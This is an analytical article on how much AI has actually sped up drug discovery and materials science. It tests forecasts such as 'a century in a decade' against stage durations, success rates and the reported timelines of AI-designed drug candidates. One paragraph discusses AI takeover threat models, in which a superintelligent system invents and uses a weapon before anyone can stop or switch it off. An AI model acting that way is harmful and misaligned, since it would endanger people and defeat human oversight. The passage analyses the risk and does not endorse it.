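# How Much Time AI Has Saved in Experimental Science: Drug Candidates, Autonomous Laboratories and Materials Databases

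## Claims that AI will compress decades of research, and how to test them

During the 2020s artificial intelligence (AI) became a working tool in several experimental sciences. Drug companies use machine-learning programs, which learn patterns from data, to choose proteins to target and to propose molecules that might act on them. Materials scientists use similar programs to predict which crystals could exist. In a few laboratories, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. Some people who build or study AI expect far more capable systems to fit many decades of research into a few years. A compression claim is a prediction that AI will produce a stated span of scientific progress in a stated, much shorter time.

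The early drugs, crystals and robot laboratories allow a first check on these forecasts, because their makers recorded how long parts of the work took. The result depends on whether one measures a single step or the lead time, which runs from the first idea to a product in use and is how long patients and manufacturers wait. A calculation that used to take a year can finish in a minute while the medicine or battery it was done for arrives no sooner.

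### What the forecasters claimed

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". The 5-10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. By progress he means treatments that people receive, and the results he expects include the elimination of most cancer. He calls the whole exercise guesswork and is "very skeptical" of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

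In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the nonprofit Forethought argue that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. The decade starts once AI systems together contribute as much research effort as all human researchers. Their claim is wider than Amodei's because it covers technology as a whole, and they say it could hold with no progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. Slow drug trials could therefore refute Amodei's claim but not theirs.

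Microsoft made an older version of this claim about chemistry on June 21, 2023, when it launched Azure Quantum Elements, a cloud service for simulating molecules. The launch post, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Azure Quantum* (2023), ends by promising that "we can compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science" into 25. In a companion article, Microsoft's *Azure Quantum Elements aims to compress 250 years of chemistry*, chief executive Satya Nadella calls this a goal. A later Microsoft post about two more tools, *Empowering every scientist with AI-augmented scientific discovery*, states that the tools "will empower scientists" to do it, and the sentence omits materials science. Neither 2023 piece explains how Microsoft would count a year of chemistry.

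Demis Hassabis, who heads both Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that designing one drug takes on average ten years and billions of dollars. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he thought AI could cut this to "maybe months or maybe even weeks", and he said the end of disease was within reach in the next decade. His own post about the interview, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, is more cautious, with the wording "perhaps one day even solve all disease". In September, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), he said he would "like to see" the shorter drug timeline in the next couple of years.

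The claim depends heavily on what "design" means. In a podcast conversation summarised by the news site Hvylya, Hassabis separated the chemistry from the clinical trials. He expected a full drug design engine in five to ten years and acknowledged that the trials were the harder problem. Hvylya puts the trials alone at a decade or more. The ten years in the television interview can therefore hardly be the time for design, or the "months" the time for the whole path.

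Claims that computation could speed up research predate modern AI. On June 24, 2011, President Obama announced the Materials Genome Initiative, a US programme to speed up the development of new materials by combining computation, shared data and experiment (Executive Office of the President, *Fact Sheet*, 2012). The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) set the goal of bringing new materials from discovery into use "at least twice as fast" as was then possible, and much more cheaply. The Council put the usual time from initial research to first use at 10 to 20 years, but acknowledged that the actual reduction was hard to predict. It also cited a National Research Council estimate that better computational tools could shorten the cycle to two or three years.

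| Claim | Old span | New span | Ratio | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2011 | 10–20 years per material | less than half | more than 2 | 2011 |
| Microsoft, 2023 | 250 years of chemistry and materials science | 25 years | 10 | 2023 |
| Amodei, 2024 | 50–100 years of biology | 5–10 years | about 10 | arrival of "powerful AI" |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | 100 years of technology | 10 years | 10 | AI research effort equals human effort |
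| Hassabis on CBS News, 2025 | 10 years per drug | months or weeks | 20 (six months) to 260 (two weeks) | not stated |

Three of the five ratios are ten, each for a different body of science. Amodei's comes from a guess that AI could multiply the rate of major discoveries by ten or more, and MacAskill and Moorhouse chose "a century in a decade" as a threshold, which their model comfortably exceeds. In these claims, ten is a rough figure for "a lot faster".

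The table also mixes two kinds of claim. Hassabis and the Council were talking about how long one drug or one material takes. The other three claims concern total progress in a field, which can be ten times faster without any single project getting shorter if the field runs ten times as many projects. The extra results would still arrive only after the usual lead time, so a drug started on the first day of Amodei's window, with a lead time of ten years, would reach no patient within five years. His forecast therefore needs short lead times as well as many parallel projects, and he gives a figure of about one year from end to end for a drug that works very well. That figure is easier to check against records than "100 years of biology".

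### Why arguments about takeover depend on speed

Some arguments about AI risk rely on the same forecasts. In a takeover scenario, a superintelligent system (one far more able than any human), or the people who control it, overpowers everyone else. In one common version, the system invents a weapon that nobody else has and uses it before rivals can copy it, defend against it or switch the system off. This works only if the whole path from idea to working device is short. Designing a weapon in an afternoon gives little advantage if building and testing it takes eight years, during which governments notice and other laboratories catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who count takeover as one danger among several, illustrate faster progress by replaying history from 1925 at ten times the speed. In this version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts,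 and Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba. Takeover arguments that rely on hacking, persuasion or people's willingness to hand over control need less new technology, so evidence of long lead times weakens them less.

### The path from idea to use

A new drug usually starts with target identification, the choice of a molecule in the body, most often a protein, for the drug to act on. In hit finding, researchers search for compounds that affect the target at all. In lead optimisation, chemists alter the best of these compounds to make them stronger, safer and easier for the body to absorb, until they settle on one, the preclinical candidate. Safety studies in cells and animals follow. If the regulator allows it, researchers then give the compound to a first volunteer, which begins Phase I, a small trial mainly of safety. In Phase II, they look for early signs that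 the drug works in patients, and in Phase III they test this in a larger group. The company then submits its evidence for regulatory review and launches the drug after approval.

Software can do a good deal of the early work, but much of the rest is waiting for experiments to run. Amodei estimates that cell experiments take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and human studies often take years.

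The National Science and Technology Council divided the path of a new material from discovery to use into seven stages. Discovery finds a substance with a promising property, and development turns it into a form that people can make and study reliably. In property optimisation, researchers adjust composition and processing to meet an application's requirements. Systems design and integration fits the material into a product, such as a battery or an aircraft part. Certification establishes that it meets the standards for that use. Manufacturing brings production up to commercial scale, and deployment covers use in the field, including upkeep and later recovery of the material. Teams at different institutions often handle different stages and have few chances to pass lessons back. The Council hoped that shared data would let some stages overlap, but accepted that the later ones must happen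 in order, since a part has to be designed before it can be certified.

Fourteen years later, Vaia, Iannacchione and Rollett (2025), in *Revolutionizing Materials Science and Technology to Secure Our Future*, still described a sequential process that takes 15 to 20 years or more, while the products that use the materials have design and production cycles of one to three years. They write that "accelerating individual steps in research does not automatically translate to an overall acceleration".

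Outsiders can also time a drug's development more easily than a material's. Companies register clinical trials publicly and regulators publish approvals, so the dates of much of a drug's history are public. Materials have no such register, and the same alloy may be in use in one product and years from certification in another.

### Four quantities that headlines mix

Throughput is the number of items a stage handles per unit of time, such as molecules screened in a week. Stage speedup is the old duration of one stage divided by its new duration. End-to-end speedup is the old lead time divided by the new lead time, where lead time includes every stage and the waiting between them. The chance of success is the share of programmes that end in a product in use, and attrition is the loss of programmes along the way.

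Microsoft's 2023 announcement mixes several kinds of claim. Microsoft says users can search tens of millions of candidate materials instead of thousands, which raises throughput by a factor of roughly 10,000. It also says "certain" simulations run 500,000 times faster, so that a year's computing takes a minute, but this speeds up one type of calculation, which is only part of a research stage. For some customers, the time from "project kick-off to solution" fell from six months to one week, a factor of 26, though the "solution" is probably a result on a computer because the service is for simulation. Microsoft also describes compressing 250 years of progress into 25, a factor of ten. The only named customer to report a speedup in its companion article is the chemicals company Johnson Matthey, whose Misbah Sarwar says certain quantum chemistry calculations run twice as fast. None of these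 figures measures the chance that a candidate will work. Google DeepMind's description of its predicted crystals as worth some 800 years of knowledge also refers to the number of candidates.

If a field starts *N* programmes a year and each has a probability *p* of reaching use, *N* × *p* products come out each year once the pipeline has filled. The lead time *T* determines how long the filling takes. If a programme has to pass *k* stages, then *p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ, where each factor is the share of programmes entering that stage that pass it. For example, using invented figures, 100 starts a year with a 10% chance of success produce ten products a year. If software lets the field start 1,000 programmes a year, output rises to 100 products only if the extra 900 ideas are as good as the first 100 and there are enough animals, patients and factories to test them all. If the extra ideas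 are worse, *p* falls and output rises by less. *T* does not change in any of these cases. Raising *p* increases output without any rise in throughput or speed, and for drugs, where most programmes fail, it may be the most valuable of the four quantities to improve.

### What a fair test needs

Testing a claim of time saved requires a start and an end that outsiders can date. In 2011, the National Science and Technology Council defined its 10 to 20 years as the time from initial research to first use, but illustrated the figure with a different endpoint. Its example was the lithium-ion battery, which took 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to "wide market adoption" in the late 1990s. Sony sold lithium-ion batteries in 1991, so counting to first use shortens the example by several years without any faster research.

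A newer claim is easier to test. The MIT Materials Research Laboratory's *Materials Day 2025 Explores Challenges and Breakthroughs in Extreme Materials* reports that Matthew Draper of the US Department of Defense said at a 2025 event that, by mid-2027, researchers using its network would go from a concept to metal samples and certification data in less than three months. Meeting that target would not mean that a part had been certified or put into service.

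The baseline has to come from comparable work. In June 2011 the Initiative's own baseline was 10 to 20 years, but eleven months later the Executive Office of the President put it at 20 years or more from discovery to commercial products. A material that took nine years would be more than twice as fast by the second figure but barely faster than the low end of the first. The type of problem matters too. Friedersdorf and Warren (2025), in *Accelerating Materials Innovation*, report that the greatest successes came where theory and software were already mature, as with metal alloys, and that a new material close in composition to a known one is usually relatively easy to develop. Comparing the development time of such an alloy with the average for all new materials would credit the method with time saved because the problem was easier. The Johnson Matthey figure has a related flaw as evidence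 about AI, because Sarwar's team got its twofold gain by moving from local computers to a larger cloud system.

Finally, the test has to count every programme that started, including those that failed, stalled or lost their funding. People write up the fast successes, and an average over those alone would show a speedup even if the method did nothing. The Initiative's claim is the only one in the table old enough to judge, and the evidence for it does not meet this requirement. Friedersdorf and Warren refer to case studies of alloys developed in a fraction of the traditional time for a US Navy aircraft and US Mint coins. The National Science Foundation's part of the Initiative alone has well over 200 active projects, so a handful of successes cannot show how the typical project fared.

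The National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023) does not settle the matter either. After more than $1 billion of federal investment, its committee still gave 10 to 20 years or more as the typical time and treated "twice as fast" as a future goal. That estimate is weak evidence of what had changed since 2011, because its footnote repeats the battery example from that year. The committee did recommend that researchers treat data as research output on the same footing as new materials, including negative results, which are needed to work out *p*.

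## How time saved in one stage changes the total

Speeding up one stage of developing a drug or material can save at most the time that stage used to take. Given how long each stage took before, a short formula converts the speedups of individual stages into a speedup for the whole process.

### The formula and its origin in computing

Let *t*ᵢ be the old duration of stage *i*. If the stages follow one another, the old lead time is *T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₖ. A stage that becomes *s*ᵢ times faster takes *t*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ. With *f*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ/*T* for the share of the old lead time that stage *i* took up, the end-to-end speedup is

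*S* = 1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + … + *f*ₖ/*s*ₖ)

A stage that nobody has sped up has *s* = 1 and adds its full share to the sum. If a project spends half its time on calculation and half on testing, making the calculation 100 times faster gives *S* = 1/(0.005 + 0.5) ≈ 1.98.

Computer engineers call the two-part version Amdahl's law. In the 1960s, some designers hoped to build faster machines by joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, defended the single processor, partly because some programs create data-management work that burdens every processor. If *N* processors can split a share *P* of the work, the speedup is *S* = 1/((1 − *P*) + *P*/*N*). As *N* grows, *S* approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *P*) (*Moore's Law*, UMSL course notes on parallel computing).

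In research, 1 − *P* is the share of the lead time that software does not shorten. A twofold overall speedup is possible only if the stages that software speeds up originally took at least half the lead time, and a tenfold speedup only if they took at least nine-tenths. A tool that speeds up only the discovery of new materials therefore could not meet the Materials Genome Initiative's goal of "at least twice as fast" unless discovery took at least half of the 10 to 20 years.

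### A drug programme in numbers

Stage durations are usually taken from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Paul, Mytelka, Dunwiddie and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, which models research productivity using a typical duration and success rate for each stage. According to *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, a literature review by Kimmitt and Vieira (2020), these figures came from Lilly's own records and those of 13 large companies in the Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum, through which drug companies pool such data. *Pharmaceutical Probability of Success*, a comparison of such datasets, gives 2007 as the end of the data and lists the number of compounds as unknown. The figures are therefore assumptions based on large companies' averages, and using them to judge a single new programme raises further problems.

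| Stage | Years | Share of lead time | Share that pass | Entrants needed per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 1.0 | 7% | 80% | 24.3 |
| Hit to lead | 1.5 | 11% | 75% | 19.4 |
| Lead optimisation | 2.0 | 15% | 85% | 14.6 |
| Preclinical safety studies | 1.0 | 7% | 69% | 12.4 |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 11% | 54% | 8.6 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 19% | 34% | 4.6 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 19% | 70% | 1.6 |
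| Submission to launch | 1.5 | 11% | 91% | 1.1 |
| Whole path | 13.5 | 100% | 4.1% | |

The years and pass rates come from Paul and colleagues' model, and the other columns are calculated from them. The first three stages, from a chosen target to a preclinical candidate, take 4.5 years, a third of the total. If software cut them to 13 months, those stages would be 4.2 times faster, but the total would fall only from 13.5 years to 10.1, an end-to-end speedup of 1.3. Even if the three stages took no time, the remaining nine years would limit the end-to-end speedup to 1.5.

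Other datasets change this ceiling only a little. DiMasi and colleagues (2016), whose work Kimmitt and Vieira review, found that the time from the start of human testing to approval was 96.8 months, almost exactly the eight years in the table. A newer benchmark from the data company Norstella, reported in Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly tops new biopharma ranking on launch success, development speed*, is 9.3 years from Phase I to approval, which would lower the ceiling to 1.44. The early stages are less certain, because Kimmitt and Vieira found little data on time spent before human trials. But even if the first three stages took nine years, twice the figure in the table, eliminating them would only double the speed.

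### What a tenfold speedup would require

A tenfold speedup would cut 13.5 years to 16 months. Submission to launch alone takes 18 months in the table, so regulators and companies would have to shorten that stage even if all the others took no time. With discovery at 13 months, about three months would remain for animal safety studies, all three trial phases and the review. Those steps used to take nine years together, so they would have to go 34 times faster. Even if discovery and the safety studies took no time, the trials and review would have to go about six times faster.

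If every stage ran ten times faster, Phase III would take three months, including the time to recruit and follow patients, and Phase III and regulatory review together would take under five months. How realistic this is depends on the disease. Kimmitt and Vieira report estimates by Abrantes-Metz and colleagues (2004) that successful HIV drugs spent an average of 24 months in these two steps, and successful Parkinson's drugs 63 months. Amodei's one-year path for a very effective drug would be a 13.5-fold speedup over the full baseline timeline.

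### Failure

The durations are for a programme that succeeds, but most fail. Multiplying the eight pass rates in the table gives a 4.1% chance of success, so a company has to start about 24 programmes, on average, to launch one drug. Two of every three candidates that reach Phase II stop there, the largest share lost at any stage.

These rates are less certain than the durations. A release from the same forum two years later, carried by BioSpace as *Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum* (2012), gives 13.7 years for the full process, close to the older total. But it says only 12% of molecules entering Phase II would reach the market, while the rates in the table imply 22%. Estimates of Phase II success alone range from 18% to 58% in the studies that Kimmitt and Vieira collect, depending on period, companies and method. From Phase I to launch, the table implies a success rate of 11.7%, near the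 industry benchmark of 10% that Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) cite in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, though they criticise how earlier researchers derived it.

In an industry that starts 100 programmes a year and launches 4.1 drugs a year, halving the 4.5 years of discovery cuts the lead time from 13.5 to 11.25 years, a 1.2-fold speedup. Programmes started before and after the change then reach the market at the same time for a while, which adds about nine launches in total before output returns to 4.1 drugs a year. Raising Phase II success from 34% to 50% instead leaves the lead time at 13.5 years but increases output to 6.1 drugs a year, nearly two more every year from then on.

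Which change produces more launches, and when, depends on how companies improve the success rate. If they do it by choosing better targets, the first extra launches arrive after 13.5 years, and by about year 18 they outnumber those from faster discovery. If they do it by running Phase II better, for example by choosing better doses, the extra launches begin after four years and always outnumber those from faster discovery. The comparison favors the better success rate in one way, because nobody has a reliable method for raising Phase II success to 50%, while faster discovery may be achievable.

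IQVIA, a consulting and clinical trials company, reached a similar view with a model that includes the cost of time. IQVIA's *A new look at R&D productivity* describes the model, which follows Paul and colleagues. For 14 major companies, it calculates how many candidates are needed in each phase to get one approval, then adds the cost of the trials and of tying up money until approval. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* uses this model to conclude that success rates are usually the most important driver of efficiency. IQVIA sells services meant to improve these rates, so its finding is at most supporting evidence.

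### Fast screening and good predictions

A company that screens more drug candidates can also be choosier, so it is easy to confuse having more candidates with having better ones. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses a statistical model to separate the two. In the model, each candidate has a score on a laboratory test and a true value, which determines whether it would succeed in people. The correlation between the score and the true value, *ρ*, is the test's predictive validity. The test ranks candidates perfectly when *ρ* is 1 and at random when it is 0. The company accepts every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. If only the best one in 1,000 passes, the company must test about 1,000 candidates for each one it accepts, so a higher threshold requires higher throughput.

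Suppose 1% of candidates would succeed and the company accepts only the best one in 1,000. At *ρ* = 0.4, Scannell and Bosley's equations give a 14% chance that an accepted candidate is a good one. Testing ten times as many candidates and accepting only the best one in 10,000 raises this to 21%, while raising *ρ* to 0.5 at the original throughput gives 23%. Extra throughput helps little when the test is poor. At *ρ* = 0.1, the same tenfold increase raises the chance only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in *ρ* mattered more than a tenfold change in throughput. They suspect that many drug researchers would consider such a change in *ρ* too small to distinguish from experimental noise.

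Poor tests also throw away good candidates. In another of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. One test with *ρ* = 0.9 finds a good candidate for every 14 screened. Three successive tests, with correlations of 0.6 between them and with the true value, find one for every 70, and a larger share of the candidates they pass are bad.

The model is a simulation, and companies can rarely measure *ρ* directly, so it can't be used to judge how good a given test is. Scannell and Bosley use it to explain why drug research became more expensive even as some of its steps became faster and cheaper. Combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related molecules at once, raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times in the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of screening libraries of compounds fell tenfold. Yet the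 inflation-adjusted cost of research per approved drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. They suspect that researchers used up the diseases for which they had highly predictive tests and moved on to others with worse ones. Tougher regulation or competition from existing medicines could also explain part of the rise.

The reasons drugs fail in trials support the same conclusion. Around 1991, according to Kimmitt and Vieira, about 40% of failures came from the way the body absorbed and processed the compound. In Phase II trials between 2008 and 2010, that cause accounted for 1% of failures, while lack of efficacy accounted for 51%. The industry had largely solved a problem of molecular design, but success rates did not recover. Companies had also moved to harder diseases, so the fix may have helped more than the success rates suggest, but faster chemistry still does little for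 a drug aimed at the wrong target.

AI could in principle raise *ρ* as well as throughput, and the gain would then far exceed what the speedup formula gives. To raise *ρ*, AI needs data that link laboratory measurements to results in patients. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, point out that drug discovery data differ in quantity and character from data in other fields, and that algorithms cannot bring their full benefit until researchers deal with the resulting difficulties. By 2026 a number of compounds designed with AI tools had entered human trials. The review *Computer-aided drug discovery* lists examples but warns against treating them as evidence that AI raises clinical success rates.

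### Queues in front of the trials

Faster discovery shortens the lead time only if the next stage has room. At the rates in the table, a company that launches one drug a year has 4.6 candidates entering Phase II each year. Each stays for 2.5 years, so about 11 or 12 are in Phase II at any time. If the company has money, staff and patients for exactly that many, Phase II has no room for more.

The company now halves its discovery time and keeps starting the same number of programmes. For 2.25 years, candidates from the slow and the fast period reach Phase II together, at twice the usual rate. Phase II can still take only 4.6 candidates a year, so a queue of about ten builds up. A new candidate then waits 2.25 years for those ten to go first, which is exactly the time saved in discovery, so patients get the drugs no sooner. If the company also uses its faster tools to start twice as many programmes,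 the queue keeps growing, and the wait gets a year longer with every year of operation.

Real companies would not let candidates pile up like this. They could drop the weaker ones, which helps only as far as their tests predict results in people, or they could run more trials. Doubling the flow into Phase II would require about 500 more volunteers a year, at the median trial size of 108 that Kimmitt and Vieira report for 2013–2015. The Phase III trials that followed would require over 500 more. Both estimates are low because they assume one trial per candidate in each phase. Adding staff may also bring diminishing returns. *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline*, which models the stages before human trials, assumes that a group of 20 scientists works at 75% efficiency and a group of 40 at 50%, so doubling the group adds only a third to its output.

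Models of the pipeline can also leave out limits on trial capacity. *Investing in a global pooled-funding mechanism for late-stage clinical trials*, an economic evaluation, simulates each trial phase with unlimited capacity, so no candidate ever waits. Actual capacity is somewhere between fixed and unlimited, and it differs between a rare disease with a few hundred patients and a common one with millions.

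### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that stages follow one another, but in practice they overlap. DiMasi and colleagues' mean lengths for the three trial phases add up to 116 months, but they found only 81 months between the start of human testing and the submission for approval. Adding the phase lengths would therefore overstate this period by more than 40%. When two stages run side by side, speeding up the shorter one saves no time because the longer one still has to finish. Overlap can also shorten the path without making any stage faster. A company that is confident in a drug can begin preparing Phase III before the Phase II results are in, at the risk of wasting the money spent on preparation if the drug fails.

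The formula also treats each programme as isolated, with fixed odds. *Net present value approaches for drug discovery* points out that the chance of finding a suitable compound probably changes as a team gains experience. A team learns the most at the end of Phase II, when it finds out whether acting on a target helps patients. On the durations in the table, that is 9.5 years after the start, or 6.1 years if discovery is cut to 13 months. The next programme could then use the result about three years sooner, and if the lessons are good, *p* would rise over successive rounds.

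Some projects skip stages. A company that tests an existing drug against a new disease doesn't need to search for a molecule, and the later stages may also be quicker. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* gives typical durations, from preclinical work to the end of Phase III, of 8.1 years for a simple repurposed drug and 10.9 years for a simple new compound. If regulators approved a drug on Phase II evidence, without waiting for Phase III, and discovery took 13 months, the end-to-end speedup based on the table's figures would rise from 1.3 to 1.8.

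The table starts after the target is chosen, so it leaves out the biology that led to the target. That work may have taken years, and AI may shorten it too. If, for illustration, it used to take three years, and both it and discovery now took no time, the speedup would be 16.5/9, or about 1.8.

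## AI drug programmes from target to first human dose

In the Eli Lilly model, a drug reaches its first volunteer 5.5 years after the company chooses a target. Finding and refining a compound takes 4.5 years, and the safety studies take one more. Companies built around AI report finding and refining a compound in 9 to 20 months. They have published fewer dates for the safety studies, and those dates give little sign that this stage has become shorter.

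Most of the evidence comes from three companies. Exscientia, which grew out of the University of Dundee in 2012, designed compounds for larger drug firms. It has since become part of Recursion, a company in Salt Lake City that runs very large numbers of cell experiments and trains its software on the results. Insilico Medicine develops its own drugs. Its lung drug rentosertib is the best documented case because *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the work step by step. Many of the paper's authors are Insilico employees. All the drugs discussed here are small molecules, which chemists can synthesise, so their timings don't carry over to antibodies, which are large proteins that living cells have to make.

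### Choosing a target

A team normally picks a target by reading existing research on a disease and then testing the idea on cells, according to *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery*, a report the medical charity Wellcome commissioned from the consultancy BCG. Software mainly reduces the time spent reading.

Insilico wanted a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and untreated patients survive for a median of two to three years. Its target-finding program, PandaOmics, scored and ranked genes using molecular measurements from patients' tissue, maps of which proteins interact, and text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials. Besides choosing the disease, the scientists restricted the search to kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on or off) that a small molecule could reach and that few others had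 pursued. Among these, PandaOmics ranked a kinase called TNIK first.

Insilico tested the method by training the programs on data published before a certain date and checking whether they picked the targets that drug companies later pursued. A program that passes this test can predict which targets the industry will pursue, but many of those targets fail. Only trials in patients can establish whether the program also picks targets that work.

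Ren and colleagues still had to test the choice of TNIK in the laboratory. When they reduced the amount of TNIK in cells from a human lung tumour, the changes associated with scarring became weaker. Their compound also reduced scarring in mice and rats with damaged lungs. However, it blocks some other kinases linked to fibrosis, including a receptor for TGF-β, one of the main signals that drive scarring, so the animal results support the compound more firmly than they support the choice of target.

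TNIK was new as a target for IPF, but other researchers had already made inhibitors of it and used X-rays to determine the protein's shape with two of them attached. That gave Insilico a head start, since its design software works from the shape of the target.

Recursion relied more on its own experiments. It says it can run up to millions of them a week, and its software looks for relationships in the results. According to pharmaphorum's *Company Profile*, an early version of this system led Recursion's scientists in 2021 to RBM39, a protein that helps cells process their genetic messages. Blocking it seemed to have the same effect as blocking CDK12, an attractive cancer target, without the same toxic side effects. The resulting drug, REC-1245, breaks down RBM39.

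Exscientia's first well-known compound, DSP-1181, did not require a search for a target. It activates the serotonin receptor 5-HT1A, which belongs to a family of receptors that Exscientia's partner, the Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, already knew well. DSP-1181's reported development time therefore excludes finding a target, while the times for rentosertib and REC-1245 include it.

### Finding the first active compounds

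In a conventional programme, machines often test a large library of existing compounds against the target to find a few that have some effect. Design software can replace much of this search by proposing new molecules or ranking known ones before anyone makes or buys them.

Insilico's design program, Chemistry42, ran 30 generative models in parallel. These models produce new molecules that resemble those in their training data, and they shared structures and scores so that each could build on the others' results. Insilico's scientists directed the program to the pocket where the enzyme TNIK binds its fuel, ATP, which is a standard approach for kinases. To avoid hitting other kinases, they asked for molecules that would also reach into a deeper pocket behind it. They then picked designs that looked new, drug-like and possible to make. Chemists synthesised these, and the first rounds of testing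 produced a series of compounds that bound TNIK at nanomolar concentrations, which is strong binding for an early series.

Software can propose far more molecules than anyone can make. For a project with the French drug company Sanofi, Exscientia considered over 1,000 combinations of targets and designed nearly 100 billion compounds, according to *Exscientia Ltd, a rapidly-growing market leader in Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven drug discovery*, a case study the University of Dundee wrote to show the impact of its research. Such figures measure computational throughput. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: from algorithmic foundations to clinical translation*, Mao and Yan (2026) list the usual quality measures for one kind of generative model: the shares of its molecules that are chemically valid, distinct from one another and absent from the training data. None of these measures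 shows whether a molecule affects the target.

James Collins of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told an interviewer that his group had used AI to generate millions of candidate antibiotics, according to Scientific Computing World's *Why the AI drug revolution hasn't delivered*. The group filtered them by computer, had chemists review the remainder and synthesised 24. Seven killed bacteria selectively, so the chemists wasted little work. One lead eliminated drug-resistant gonorrhoea bacteria while sparing harmless species, and another cleared infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA in mice. But clearing an infection in mice is an early result, and the animal safety studies and all human trials are still to come.

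### Designing, making and testing

The first active compounds rarely make good drugs. Insilico's first compounds bound TNIK well, but they barely dissolved in water, were quickly broken down by liver extracts from humans and mice, and interfered with liver enzymes that process other medicines. Insilico had to measure these faults before it could correct them, and a further round of optimisation led to rentosertib.

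Chemists develop drug candidates through a repeated design, make and test cycle. Exscientia's *ex scientia Ltd. Reaches First Delivery Milestone* describes this cycle in the company's early work with Sumitomo Dainippon. Exscientia's software proposed molecules, Sumitomo's researchers quickly made and tested small batches, and Exscientia used the results to refine its models and propose the next batch. The partners made fewer than 400 compounds over 12 months. In conventional programmes, chemists propose the molecules themselves and may need many more attempts.

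The clearest measured change is in the number of compounds that chemists have to make:

- Exscientia found DSP-1181 within 350 synthesised compounds, against a typical 2,500, according to pharmaphorum's *Exscientia claims world first as AI-created drug enters clinic*.
- EXS4318, an Exscientia compound for autoimmune diseases, was the 150th molecule that the company made, as Exscientia reports.
- Insilico made an average of about 70 per programme, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*.
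- For REC-1245, Recursion (2024) gives a figure of about 200.

Time fell by much less than the number of compounds. Insilico's 70 compounds are a 36th of the typical 2,500, but its average of about 13 months to a candidate is only about a quarter of the typical 4.5 years. REC-1245 took a twelfth of the compounds and a third of the time. If the 2,500 compounds and the 4.5 years describe the same typical project, its chemists made about 46 compounds a month. Exscientia made about 29 a month for DSP-1181 and 14 for EXS4318, while Recursion made 11 and Insilico five. The AI programmes were quicker because they needed fewer compounds, even though they made them more slowly. Smaller teams could explain some of the slower pace, since a company needs fewer chemists to make 70 molecules than 2,500.

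Each round of making and testing compounds takes time, even if there are only a few. If a round took six weeks, 13 months would allow nine, however quickly the software chose the molecules. One of Ren and colleagues' cell tests took a week from placing the cells in dishes to measuring the result. In the mouse test, they measured breathing 21 days after starting the damage to the lungs, and in a rat test of an inhaled version, they measured it on day 29. Insilico commissioned much of this work from contract laboratories, which can run several studies at once. Outsourcing in this way can also save time, and a company can do it without AI.

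Some comparisons of compound numbers mix different stages. In 2019 Exscientia gave the British company GSK a first lead compound for one of its projects after five cycles and 85 compounds. The University of Dundee compares this with the benchmark of 2,500 compounds for a whole project, but a lead still needs optimisation.

### Reported times to a preclinical candidate

The cycle ends when the company names a preclinical candidate. Companies usually give one figure for everything up to that point, without separate times for each step.

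| Programme | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Compounds made | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon) | start of "exploratory research" | end of "exploratory research" | under 12 months | 350 | Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia |
| EXS4318 (Exscientia) | start of design | candidate | 11 months | 150 | Exscientia |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | discovery of the target | candidate | about 18 months | – | Ren and colleagues |
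| Cancer drug acting on QPCTL (Insilico and Fosun) | not defined | candidate | 9 months | – | Fierce Biotech |
| ISM012-042, for bowel disease (Insilico) | not defined | candidate | 12 months | – | Fierce Biotech |
| Average of 22 Insilico programmes, 2021–2024 | not defined | candidate | about 13 months | about 70 | Fierce Biotech |
| REC-1245 (Recursion) | identification of the target | start of safety studies | under 18 months | about 200 | Recursion |
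| REC-4539, for cancer (Recursion) | not defined | candidate | about 20 months | – | Recursion |

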